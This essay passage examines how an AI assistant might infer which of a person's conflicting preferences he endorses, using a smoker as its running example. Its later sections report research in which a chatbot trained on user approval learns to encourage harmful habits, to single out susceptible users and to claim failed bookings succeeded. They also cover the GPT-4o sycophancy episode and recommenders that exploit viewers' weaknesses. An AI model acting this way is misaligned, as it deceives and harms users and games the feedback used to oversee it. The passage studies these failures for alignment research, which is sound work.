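Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, idealises preferences much further. An AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, but only so far as those wishes agreed. The proposal concerns humanity as a whole and wasn't designed to resolve one person's conflicting choices. But the condition about being more the people we wish we were makes Frankfurt's second-order desires part of the idealisation. Applied to the smoker, that condition would remove a craving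 he wishes he didn't have and keep one he is glad to have, unless more knowledge changed his mind.

Sotala objects that proposals of this kind had not satisfactorily defined the values they set out to learn or extrapolate. There is also no guarantee that two routes to full information would leave the smoker with the same wishes. If he spent his first week of idealisation in a cancer ward, he might end up with different wishes than if he spent it with contented ninety-year-old smokers.

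### Discarding choices that rest on faulty processing

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious test in 2007 and 2009, which *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) summarises. For every choice, an observer records the options and the "ancillary conditions", circumstances that may affect the choice but that the observer treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person. If the person prefers one option to another under all these conditions, the observer respects that preference. If the preference changes with the conditions, the observer draws no conclusion about that pair.

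The observer can infer more about a person's preferences by discarding suspect choices. A choice is suspect if it was made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to pay attention to information, process it, or do what they wanted.

Suppose good evidence shows that the smell of smoke disrupts the smoker's thinking, and that the smell reached him on 20 of the 27 evenings when he smoked and on no others. Discarding those 20 evenings leaves ten, and he smoked on seven of them. His choices still conflict, so the observer draws no conclusion. If the smell had reached him on all 27 evenings, only the three when he didn't smoke would remain, and the observer would conclude that he prefers not to smoke.

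This requires a record of the conditions on each evening, and evidence from outside the choices that some of those conditions impaired him. Finding that he later regretted smoking wouldn't be enough. The observer must also decide which conditions are ancillary, meaning irrelevant to what he prefers. The hour might not be, because a cigarette after dinner may be better than one before breakfast.

The test doesn't depend on what a person thinks of his own desires, so it can give odd results for Frankfurt's willing addict. He couldn't refrain even if he wanted to, so the observer might discard every occasion when he took the drug. But the steps he took in calmer moments to keep his craving alive would remain, and they would support the conclusion that he wants the drug.

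### Working from his other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different problem, which is that people care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one. Others can still predict this value, because a scorpion would threaten things they already know he cares about, such as his health. Similarly, a woman who gets vaccinated against flu probably doesn't enjoy being vaccinated. She values it as a way to avoid flu, and a system that recorded only that she values vaccination would miss the reason.

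His formula for the value of an outcome o simplifies to:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ (V(x) − V(not x)) × (P(x | o) − P(x | not o))

Here r(o) is what the outcome o is worth for its own sake. The sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects, and P gives the probabilities the person assigns to them.

Suppose a smoker values twenty more years of smoking at 10 for their own sake, and values healthy lungs at the end at 40 more than damaged ones. He thinks he has a 90 percent chance of healthy lungs if he quits and a 50 percent chance if he continues. Smoking is then worth 10 − (0.4 × 40) = −6 to him overall, so the system would conclude that he values quitting. If he wrongly believed that smoking lowered the chance only to 85 percent, it would be worth 10 − (0.05 × 40) = +8. The system therefore needs to know his beliefs, and its designer has to decide whether to correct them.

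It also needs r, which is the number in dispute for the smoker. If smoking is worth 20 to him for its own sake instead of 10, the total with his original beliefs becomes +4. The system could try to estimate r from how often he smokes, but it would again risk counting the craving as a value. The scorpion case is easier, because hardly anybody values having a scorpion in the bedroom for its own sake.

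The approaches can disagree about the same smoker:

| Approach | He wishes he had no craving | He is glad of his craving | He wrongly thinks smoking is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order preferences take precedence | Quitting | Smoking | Smoking, if he is content to want it |
| Informed preferences | Unclear if he already knows the facts and still craves | Smoking, if the facts wouldn't change his mind | Quitting, if the facts would change his mind |
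| Discarding suspect choices | Quitting, if his remaining choices all favour it | Smoking, if his remaining choices all favour it | Smoking, unless something impaired his ability to take in the facts |
| Inference from his other values | Quitting, if the harm to his other aims outweighs what smoking is worth in itself | Smoking, if it doesn't | Depends on whether the system uses his beliefs or correct ones |

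### Why the higher order should win

Armstrong lets higher-order preferences overrule all lower ones, but he presents this as a simplification, because it wasn't clear how to weigh them against each other. The rule has the odd consequence that a man who mildly wishes he cared less about football would lose his season ticket, however much he loved the game. *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions a similar worry, that someone may want to stop procrastinating, but not if this would make them much less imaginative.

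The post also gives a case in which the preference that needs correcting is second-order. Many people would agree that their choice between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. In a well-known joke, a diner breaks this rule by ordering apple pie instead of blueberry, then switching to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. But somebody who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy also lets the other slices affect the choice, and this seems reasonable. Armstrong's solution is a third-order preference that favors the cake-eater's choice over the general rule.

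That gives the right answer, but mainly because the third-order preference took account of a case that the rule had overlooked, not because its level is higher. Few people have ever considered their third-order preferences about cigarettes, so a system that always followed the highest-level preference might rely on the smoker's least considered opinion.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) made the basic objection to Frankfurt that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't give any of the competing desires special authority. If the smoker wants his wish to quit to prevail, we still need a reason to count that second-order want as more truly his than the craving. He might not care whether the second-order want prevails, just as the wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires prevails. A third-order desire could support it, but would raise the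 same question.

Frankfurt had anticipated this regress and answered that a person can stop it by committing himself decisively to one of his desires, because he has then decided that no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson calls this arbitrary if it just means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If the commitment itself matters, he argues, then commitment is a more basic idea than higher-order desire, and people mostly commit to courses of action without first surveying their desires.

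Watson bases his own account on the difference between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet but see nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and aims that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. The smoker may judge that being alive for his daughter's wedding matters more than tonight's cigarette. That judgement is about what to do, and it also gives him a reason to want his craving not to lead him to smoke.

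The system should therefore ask the smoker, "Is smoking worth it to you, and why?" His answer would give the judgement behind his desire, and the system could then compare his reasons with his other values, much as de Font-Reaulx proposes. If it asked, "Do you wish you didn't want to smoke?", he would be reporting another desire, which might come from shame or a passing mood.

Watson's account also stops the regress in a different way. A person can reject some of his values only by relying on others, so he can't reject them all at once. This explains why criticism of a desire has to start from something the person values. His values may still be bad or conflict with each other. Watson accepts that some conflicts may have no resolution, and Frankfurt says that a person whose second-order desires conflict may have no second-order volition. If the smoker is as divided about his craving as he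 is about cigarettes, he has no endorsed preference for a system to report.

### The calm man and the craving man

Watson's test gives priority to calm moments, but he sees a difficulty in that a desire can temporarily change a person's judgement as well as his behaviour. After dinner, the smoker may sincerely think a cigarette is worth having, although he thought otherwise that afternoon and will again the next morning. Watson discounts the evening judgement because the smoker himself, before and after, regrets having been influenced in this way and thinks he should guard against it.

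That is a good reason when the earlier and later judgements agree and the man knows what the craving is like. But being calm doesn't make a person accurate. In a 1998 field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The hungry workers may have overestimated how much they would want a Mars bar, or the well-fed ones may have underestimated it. Infante and colleagues point out that the inconsistency doesn't show which choice was more rational.

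The smoker may also be calmest just after a cigarette, so a system that waited for him to relax before asking about smoking would ask when quitting seemed easiest. It would do better to compare his answers at several times, including on mornings after he has gone without cigarettes, when he knows what he missed and what he gained by not smoking.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a woman with an eating disorder severely restricts what she eats, endorses doing so, and is proud when she resists her hunger. In Frankfurt's terms, the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. If higher-order preferences take precedence, the system should treat her hunger as a bias and help her eat less.

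Counting only informed preferences may not change this, since she may know the medical facts and still keep her aim. Discarding suspect choices might change it, if there were evidence that the illness or lack of food had impaired her thinking. But that evidence would have to concern how she thinks, because otherwise the observer would be calling her impaired merely for reaching a conclusion the observer rejects. Watson could say she is deceiving herself about her body or her future, though someone would then have to judge what counts as self-deception.

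Her other values may be the best guide to which preferences she endorses. She may also want to finish her degree, travel with friends and have the energy to play the violin, and restricting food threatens all of these. A system could point this out by appealing only to things she already cares about. This approach fails if she values thinness more than everything else combined, and the illness may be the reason she does.

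The other case is close to one of Watson's own, in which a man believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. Watson contrasts him with someone who chooses celibacy but recognises that he is giving up something good. The first man sees no loss in abstaining, and does not consider his attraction to other people a reason to act on it. Suppose that his desires are harmless, and that he condemns them because his upbringing taught him to. A system that deferred to his second-order desires would treat his sexuality as a bias and help him to suppress it.

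Watson gives one way to question the man's condemnation. People can absorb attitudes from their upbringing that don't match what they value. Someone may feel guilty at the thought of divorce, and even call divorce wicked, while seeing no justification for staying married. The guilt is then as foreign to the person's judgement as a craving would be, and the person may judge in favour of what they desire. A system should therefore look for signs that the man's condemnation is only a feeling of guilt, or that it depends on a factual belief he might give up. But he might examine the condemnation carefully for years and still agree with it.

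The woman, the man and the smoker who hates his craving each have an ordinary bodily desire, disown it, and want a different one to prevail. Most people would want an assistant to help the smoker against his craving, but not to help the woman against her hunger or the man against his attraction. That distinction depends on a judgement about what is good for people, for example that food and harmless love are good for them and nicotine isn't. Someone has to supply that judgement, because it doesn't follow from the order of the desires.

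### Feeds that frustrate second-order desires

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies Frankfurt's distinction to the programs that rank social media posts. Brown argues that these programs frustrate second-order desires by design, because they rely mainly on behaviour that is a poor guide to those desires. Brown reproduces a simplified ranking formula in which a predicted share counts ten times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like.

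A user who skips one video and watches another for twelve seconds may enjoy videos like the second and want more. She may also have found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or hated it, or her husband may have started talking to her. Brown adds that watching for a few seconds is barely a decision, so it can hardly show what someone would decide on reflection. The point goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that a person's preferences can't be inferred from their actions alone. Brown gives the example of a smoker. An observer who sees him light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another packet.

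Brown is right that a single click or a few seconds of viewing can't reveal second-order desires, but some behaviour can. One example is the daily limits that participants set in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, which Brown cites. Engagement rankings don't always frustrate people, either. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets ranked for engagement, except for political ones. The simplified formula also subtracts points for likely clickbait, which is a crude allowance for what users might not endorse.

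Brown's main remedy is to give users more control, through surveys, a choice of ranking programs from other organisations, or recommenders they can talk to. All of these depend on people knowing what they endorse, which they may not. Brown gives the example of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and a "sapphic" playlist. If they had shown her only what she asked for, she probably wouldn't have seen these.

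This kind of control could be worse for the man who fears the devil. He could ask a recommender to hide everything that appealed to his attraction, and it would do what he endorsed while removing things that might have led him to reconsider. Brown suggests that the system could tell users how it has classified them and ask whether they want more of the same. House might have welcomed the question, but the man who fears the devil might find it threatening. Asking could also change the preference the system was trying to learn.

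### Whether there is an inner agent to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt an assumption behind the proposals so far, that a person has some preferences underneath the conflict and the difficulty lies in finding them. They criticize what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. They argue that this approach treats people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells, and that economists study how the shell causes errors but don't explain how the agent inside would arrive at consistent preferences.

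In one of their examples, students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted at least $7.12 to part with it, while others, who could choose between a mug and money, typically valued it at $3.12. Being told that you already own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. Psychology can explain the gap without establishing which price was mistaken, or whether the students' true valuation lay somewhere in between.

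Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has perfect intelligence, information and self-control but otherwise resembles an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They argue that it is a mistake to attribute context-dependent choices to errors of reasoning. If they are right, SuperReasoner could still pick cake on some days and fruit on others, depending on where each is placed.

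To model the smoker with perfect self-control, a system has to specify which of his wishes would be in control. If it chooses the wish to quit, it has assumed which preference he endorses, which is what it was trying to infer.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity has made one, because prices can be ranked objectively. The smoker's case falls between the electricity and the mugs. Smoking and quitting can't be ranked objectively, but he may himself reject one of his choices, which the students with the mugs had no reason to do. A system can use that rejection as evidence, provided that he rejects the choice at night as well as in the morning, or at least accepts at night that he will regret it.

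Defenders of purified preferences have replied in different ways. Hausman defines a preference as a comparison that takes in everything the person considers relevant, and says addiction and weakness of will are reasons to doubt that someone's preferences are a good guide to their welfare. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful and asks how economists can then measure people's welfare without paternalism when their choices are inconsistent.

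*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to keep the idea of purified preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, an observer can ask which of the smoker's preferences would have to change for the whole set to be coherent, without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him.

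This answers the psychological objection, but an editor can usually remove a contradiction in more than one way. The smoker's preferences would become coherent if he lost his craving or if he stopped caring about his lungs. Choosing the smaller change might favor removing the craving, since the wish to be healthy probably supports more of his other plans. But that depends on the person, and it might not be true of a smoker whose friendships all began on smoking breaks.

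### Aiming at something other than preferences

Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Hausman holds that preferences are useful as evidence of well-being, because people usually have reasonable beliefs about what is good for them. But he denies that well-being consists in satisfying preferences, even well-informed and rational ones. On this view, the smoker's evening cigarettes and his wish to quit are both evidence about his well-being, and neither determines what is good for him just because it is his preference. The system would also need other evidence, such as his health and how his evenings go, and a theory of well-being to interpret it.

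Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to preferences as a foundation for a different reason. They see preferences as products of people's values and norms, which a single ranking leaves out. They propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses a related idea, "thick models of value", which would describe values and norms with enough structure for a system to apply them in new situations and to tell lasting values from fleeting preferences.

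For the smoker, such a description might say that he cares about his health, half an hour of calm and company on the balcony. That would explain both the cigarettes and the gift, and it might suggest ways to give him calm and company without smoking. A system couldn't produce this description from a list of his choices alone. It would need to know his reasons and have some way to tell a lasting value from a fleeting preference. If the test is what he would stand by on reflection, the difficulties with endorsement return.

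Role standards, which set out how an assistant in a given role should behave, avoid more of these problems. A household assistant's standard might be to buy what its owner asks for, never suggest addictive products unprompted, and keep any limit he has set until a day after he asks to lift it. The assistant could follow these rules without deciding what he really wants. A similar standard could tell an assistant not to help anyone starve themselves. This would cover the woman who endorses restricting her food, and the assistant wouldn't have to claim to know her true preferences.

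But standards depend on who agrees to them. If the man who fears the devil lives among the people who taught him that fear, they may condemn his desires as firmly as he does and negotiate rules for their assistants that reflect this.

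## Systems that change the preferences they learn from

A household assistant acts on what it infers about the smoker, and its actions can change how he behaves, what he wants and even what he endorses. Most methods for learning what he wants treat his wants as fixed while a system studies them.

### How a reading confirms itself

Suppose the assistant sees him smoke on 27 of 30 evenings and concludes that he values smoking. It adds cigarettes to the shopping list, so there is always a packet in the kitchen. The next month he smokes on 29 of 30 evenings, because he never runs out and the sight of the packet sets off his craving. Under the noisily rational rule, the estimated gap in value between smoking and not smoking, multiplied by β, rises from ln 9 (about 2.2) to ln 29 (about 3.4), so the assistant becomes more confident that cigarettes belong on the list.

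An assistant that assumed he wanted to quit would also find that his choices supported its assumption, even though his values were the same. It keeps cigarettes out of the house, so he smokes on only 10 evenings, when he can be bothered to walk to the shop. The estimate is then ln 0.5, or about −0.7, so he appears to prefer not smoking.

Both assistants left their own shopping out of the model. They could learn how much having a packet in the house affects his smoking by recording whether there is one each evening, and sometimes deciding at random whether there will be. They would still have to decide whether his behavior on evenings with a packet or on evenings without one is the better guide to his values.

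Buying the cigarettes may also change what the man wants, because in Becker and Murphy's model each cigarette strengthens the habit. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that, even without addiction, people often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. This happens mostly when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. An ambivalent smoker's preferences may therefore be especially hard for an assistant to infer and especially easy for it to change.

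What a person endorses can change too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

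### A model in which the reward function can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of planning in steps. It has states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. They add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything in the person that affects how they would rate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

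T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person's cognitive state from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. A person in one cognitive state can also rate what would happen to them in another. For example, a smoker who wants to quit can say now whether he wants somebody to buy him cigarettes during a relapse.

In one of their examples, an AI system can turn a man into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories, which he hates beforehand and wants afterwards. The same numbers work for the smoker. Suppose that buying cigarettes one evening means that he has relapsed by the next, and that leaving them off the list means that he wants to quit the next evening. He rates the assistant's choice as follows:

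| His state when he rates it | Leaving cigarettes off the list | Buying them |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to quit | 10 | −100 |
| Has relapsed | −100 | 100 |

The assistant should never buy cigarettes, even during a relapse, if it is judged by the quitter's ratings, but should always buy them if it is judged by the relapsed man's. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

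Suppose he wants to quit at the start and the assistant plans for 30 evenings. If the assistant adds up the ratings he gives at the time each evening, buying every evening gives a total of 2,800, from −100 once and 100 on the other 29 evenings. Never buying gives a total of only 300. The assistant therefore does best by causing the relapse, although he would have forbidden it at the start.

Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others. Applied to the smoker, they give these results:

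| Objective | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His, each evening as it comes | Buys every evening | Rewards causing the relapse |
| Final reward | His at the end, applied to every evening | Buys every evening | Ignores his earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | His at the start | Never buys if it met him while he wanted to quit, always buys if it met him in a relapse | Fixes whatever he wanted when it first learned about him |
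| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the assistant | Never buys | Would follow him into a relapse he was going to have anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | His each evening, provided the assistant doesn't alter how his preferences develop | Never buys | Rules out helping him change for the better |
| Myopic reward | His tonight, ignoring all later evenings | Leaves cigarettes off while he wants to quit, buys them once he has relapsed | Keeps a relapse going |
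| Privileged reward | Those of the state that the designer considers correct | Whatever that state favours | Somebody has to choose the state |
| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every state he could be in | Never buys | Lets either state veto any change |

Optimising one fixed reward function doesn't always protect the person it belongs to. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function pushes him into poetry, but he hates being a poet. The assistant keeps pushing him because it counts only the ratings he gave at the start.

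Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table themselves. A policy passes only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one that can't be improved under one of these reward functions without scoring worse under another. For the smoker, every purchase lowers the quitter's total by 110, so only doing nothing passes. The relapsed man would rate 30 evenings of doing nothing at −3,000, but it still passes because it is the baseline for the comparison.

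The meaning of doing nothing is also unclear here. In the table, it means leaving cigarettes off the list. If it meant having no assistant, the smoker would do his own shopping and might well buy a packet. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to define in practice.

### The same numbers with a different story

Now suppose the man begins as a smoker who doesn't want to stop, and the assistant can send him a daily reminder to quit. While he smokes, he rates each reminder at −100. If the reminders work, he later rates each one at 100 and is glad the assistant ignored his complaints. The table of ratings is the same as before, with reminders in place of cigarettes.

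Many people would approve of the reminders but not the cigarettes. An objective that uses only the ratings and how they change cannot distinguish the two cases. Both are favored under real-time reward and ruled out under the cautious objectives. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a personal trainer who nudges a tired woman off the couch. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the assumption needed to distinguish the cases has to come from outside the data, although here the system already knows every reward function.

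Carroll and colleagues argue that 29 happy evenings can be said to outweigh one bad one only if a man's different selves rate on the same scale. A defence of real-time reward that relies on the ratings being right therefore relies on this assumption too. A quitter who understood the rule would also have a reason to exaggerate, because to stop the assistant over 30 evenings he would have to rate the first packet below −2,600. His relapsed self could then raise his ratings in response, and neither self would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

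Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With these numbers, causing a relapse gives the assistant more reward only if it plans for at least three evenings, so a shorter horizon would prevent it. But a short horizon also makes the system ignore later harms. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the service less over time, and avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, where the system can permanently change one to the other. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the average reward after it exceeds the best average available without it.

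These tiny examples show what each objective could permit, not how often real systems would do it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should take priority. They also point out that their model rates actions but has no direct way to rate a change from one reward function to another. The smoker's wish not to become a man who is glad to smoke therefore appears only indirectly, in his low rating for the packet.

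Kanwal and Tran focus on such changes. They want developers to govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop, so that the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This standard could justify treating reminders differently from cigarettes, since information about health could drive the change with reminders, while addiction drives it with cigarettes. But applying the standard still requires judgement, because Alice also endorsed her new eating habits, and someone has to say why her endorsement shouldn't count.

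### Training a chatbot on approval

Many people now describe their conflicts to a chatbot, and some chatbots learn from users' reactions. A user who presses a thumbs-up button usually does so within moments of reading the answer, so the button records a revealed preference of that moment, much as a click does. If the smoker asks after dinner whether one cigarette would really matter, he may well prefer to hear that it wouldn't.

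In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns from such reactions. One language model played the users and rated another model's answers. In each round, the researchers trained the second model towards its best-rated answers and away from its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations. Some simulated users asked for help with a personal problem, such as smoking, gambling or drugs. Others wanted a booking, advice about trying something risky, or an opinion on politics.

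The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training, and almost all its answers were acceptable at first. When every simulated user rewarded harmful validation, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. It encouraged users to continue taking drugs or keep up other harmful habits, even when they were struggling to stop. It also learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the errors and disliked hearing about them.

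Most people who ask for help with an addiction probably don't reward bad advice. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of susceptible users, whose background information suggested they were easily led or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this without any mention of gullibility in their background information. An average over all users would hardly show the harm.

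Neither of the two main remedies was reliable:

| Remedy or check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mixing in data from safety training, up to 75 percent of the total | Harmful behaviour fell little, but scores on safety tests improved |
| Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data | Often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them |
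| Testing the trained model on standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity | Often found no change, and none when 2 percent of users were susceptible |

Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. So if a system writes that a cigarette will help a smoker cope, that is poor evidence that it has understood what is good for him.

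The users were all simulated, and the researchers chose what they would reward. The researchers also concede that some of the situations are unrealistic. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results, so the effect is probably not peculiar to one model, but all the models tested are far smaller than today's leading ones. The experiment shows that a small group of users who reward harmful answers can be enough to produce the effect, if such a group exists and the training resembles that used in the experiment.

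The chatbot in the therapy task also had no time to change what anyone wanted, because each conversation was a single exchange. Williams and colleagues distinguish exploiting a weakness in people's feedback from altering their preferences, and they classify their results as the former. A chatbot that talked to the smoker every evening for a year could do both.

### An update that pleased people too much

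Six months after that experiment, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

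In its first explanation, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its later account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes weakened the main signal "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

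This fits what Williams and colleagues had warned about, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In an early assessment quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the problem. That assessment was not a controlled experiment.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem before release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users liked it in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of people, and OpenAI released it. A model that has learned to win people's approval in the moment will look like an improvement in a test that measures the same kind of approval.

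### Approval and later regret

More recent evidence comes from real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could weaken a person's hold on their own judgements or actions. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential than for conversations in general, and this pattern was consistent across subjects. But approval was lower where there were signs, often including an expression of regret, that the conversation had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions.

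A company that trained on the ratings alone could therefore reward the kind of conversation that some people come to regret. It is uncertain how strongly it would do so. People rate a whole conversation, so the ratings don't show which answer they liked, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The signs of regret also come only from people who expressed it in the conversation. Somebody who regretted the advice a month later, or came to endorse it as Alice did, wouldn't appear among them.

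### What written rules can do

Developers use written principles as well as approval. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it starts with the principles in its Model Spec, a published set of rules for its models, and uses signals such as thumbs-up ratings to teach models how to apply them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and plays a central part in training. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

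OpenAI already had its principles when it released the sycophantic update, so written rules can't guarantee much if another training signal rewards breaking them. They do give outsiders a standard for judging a model. But a test of compliance would have to measure something other than users' immediate approval, because *Who's in Charge?* found that people gave favourable ratings to conversations that might weaken their judgement.

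Suppose a rule let a chatbot encourage only the kinds of reliance that a user would endorse on reflection. The smoker could endorse relying on it to keep cigarettes off the shopping list. He might also turn to it for comfort each time he smokes, and after six months of being told not to worry, he might endorse that too. To test the rule, a researcher could ask him about such comfort before he starts using the chatbot and again some time after he stops. The researcher could also compare his answers with those of similar smokers who used a version that didn't reassure them. If the answers differed, the chatbot had probably influenced him, but the researcher still wouldn't know which answer should count.

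### When a system learns people's weaknesses

A system that models the smoker's biases to find his values also learns how to exploit him. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only what people value has to offer them something of value to get what it wants, while one that knows only their irrationalities can get it without giving anything in return.

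They illustrate this with a simulated recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Some features of a video concern the user's preferences, such as its genre and story. Others are tricks, such as cliffhangers, to which users are more or less susceptible. The model uses these formulas:

P(watches to the end) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²

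Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses. A value of 0 means that the user would do equally well spending the time on something else. Two invented videos show how the goals diverge:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance that the user finishes it | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
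| Thriller with cliffhangers | 0.15 | 0.05 | 82% | −5 |

The recommender chooses the thriller. In the simulation, averaged over 150 users, a recommender with access to both preferences and weaknesses got people to finish about 77 percent of its videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video closest to their preferences, people finished 46 percent, and the value to them was about +3.

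Recommenders that started with less information ended up with much the same results. One given only users' preferences did the least harm at first, but became more harmful as it inferred their weaknesses from what they finished. Another, given only the weaknesses, began by exploiting them as far as it could and became less harmful as it learned what users liked. Withholding information about biases may therefore delay exploitation, but it won't prevent it if the system can learn about those biases from behaviour.

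Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and deducing values from them. This is an objection to methods that correct for present bias or temptation, but Gorman and Armstrong's simulation only partly supports it. All the recommenders that harmed users aimed to get videos watched, so they could use any knowledge that improved their predictions for that purpose. A system that aimed at users' own good could use the same knowledge to help them, as Anwar and colleagues' method does when it offers a tempting video to keep someone from gambling.

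A system that learns the smoker's values from his behaviour also has to account for his lapses, so the danger depends largely on what the system is trying to achieve and who else can use what it has learned. An assistant that knows the smell of smoke on the balcony sets off his craving could suggest that he have his coffee in the kitchen. A tobacco company with the same information could send him a discount as he steps outside.

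## How a system should act when it cannot tell

The household assistant may never know for certain whether the smoker wants to quit, but it still has to decide what to do about his cigarettes, and leaving them where they are may be the wrong choice.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that he endorses quitting. Hiding his cigarettes would be worth +5 to him if he does and −8 if he doesn't. The possible loss is larger because a contented smoker would go without his cigarette and also learn that a machine had overruled him. Doing nothing is worth 0, and asking him first subtracts 1 for the interruption.

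If the assistant hides the cigarettes at once, the expected value is:

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1

It could instead ask him in a calm hour, when his answer is right 90 percent of the time, and hide them only if he says he wants to quit. The chance that he wants to quit and says so is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The chance that he doesn't want to quit but says he does is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. This gives:

0.63 × 5 − 0.03 × 8 − 1 = 1.91

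During a craving, his answer may be right only 60 percent of the time:

0.42 × 5 − 0.12 × 8 − 1 = 0.14

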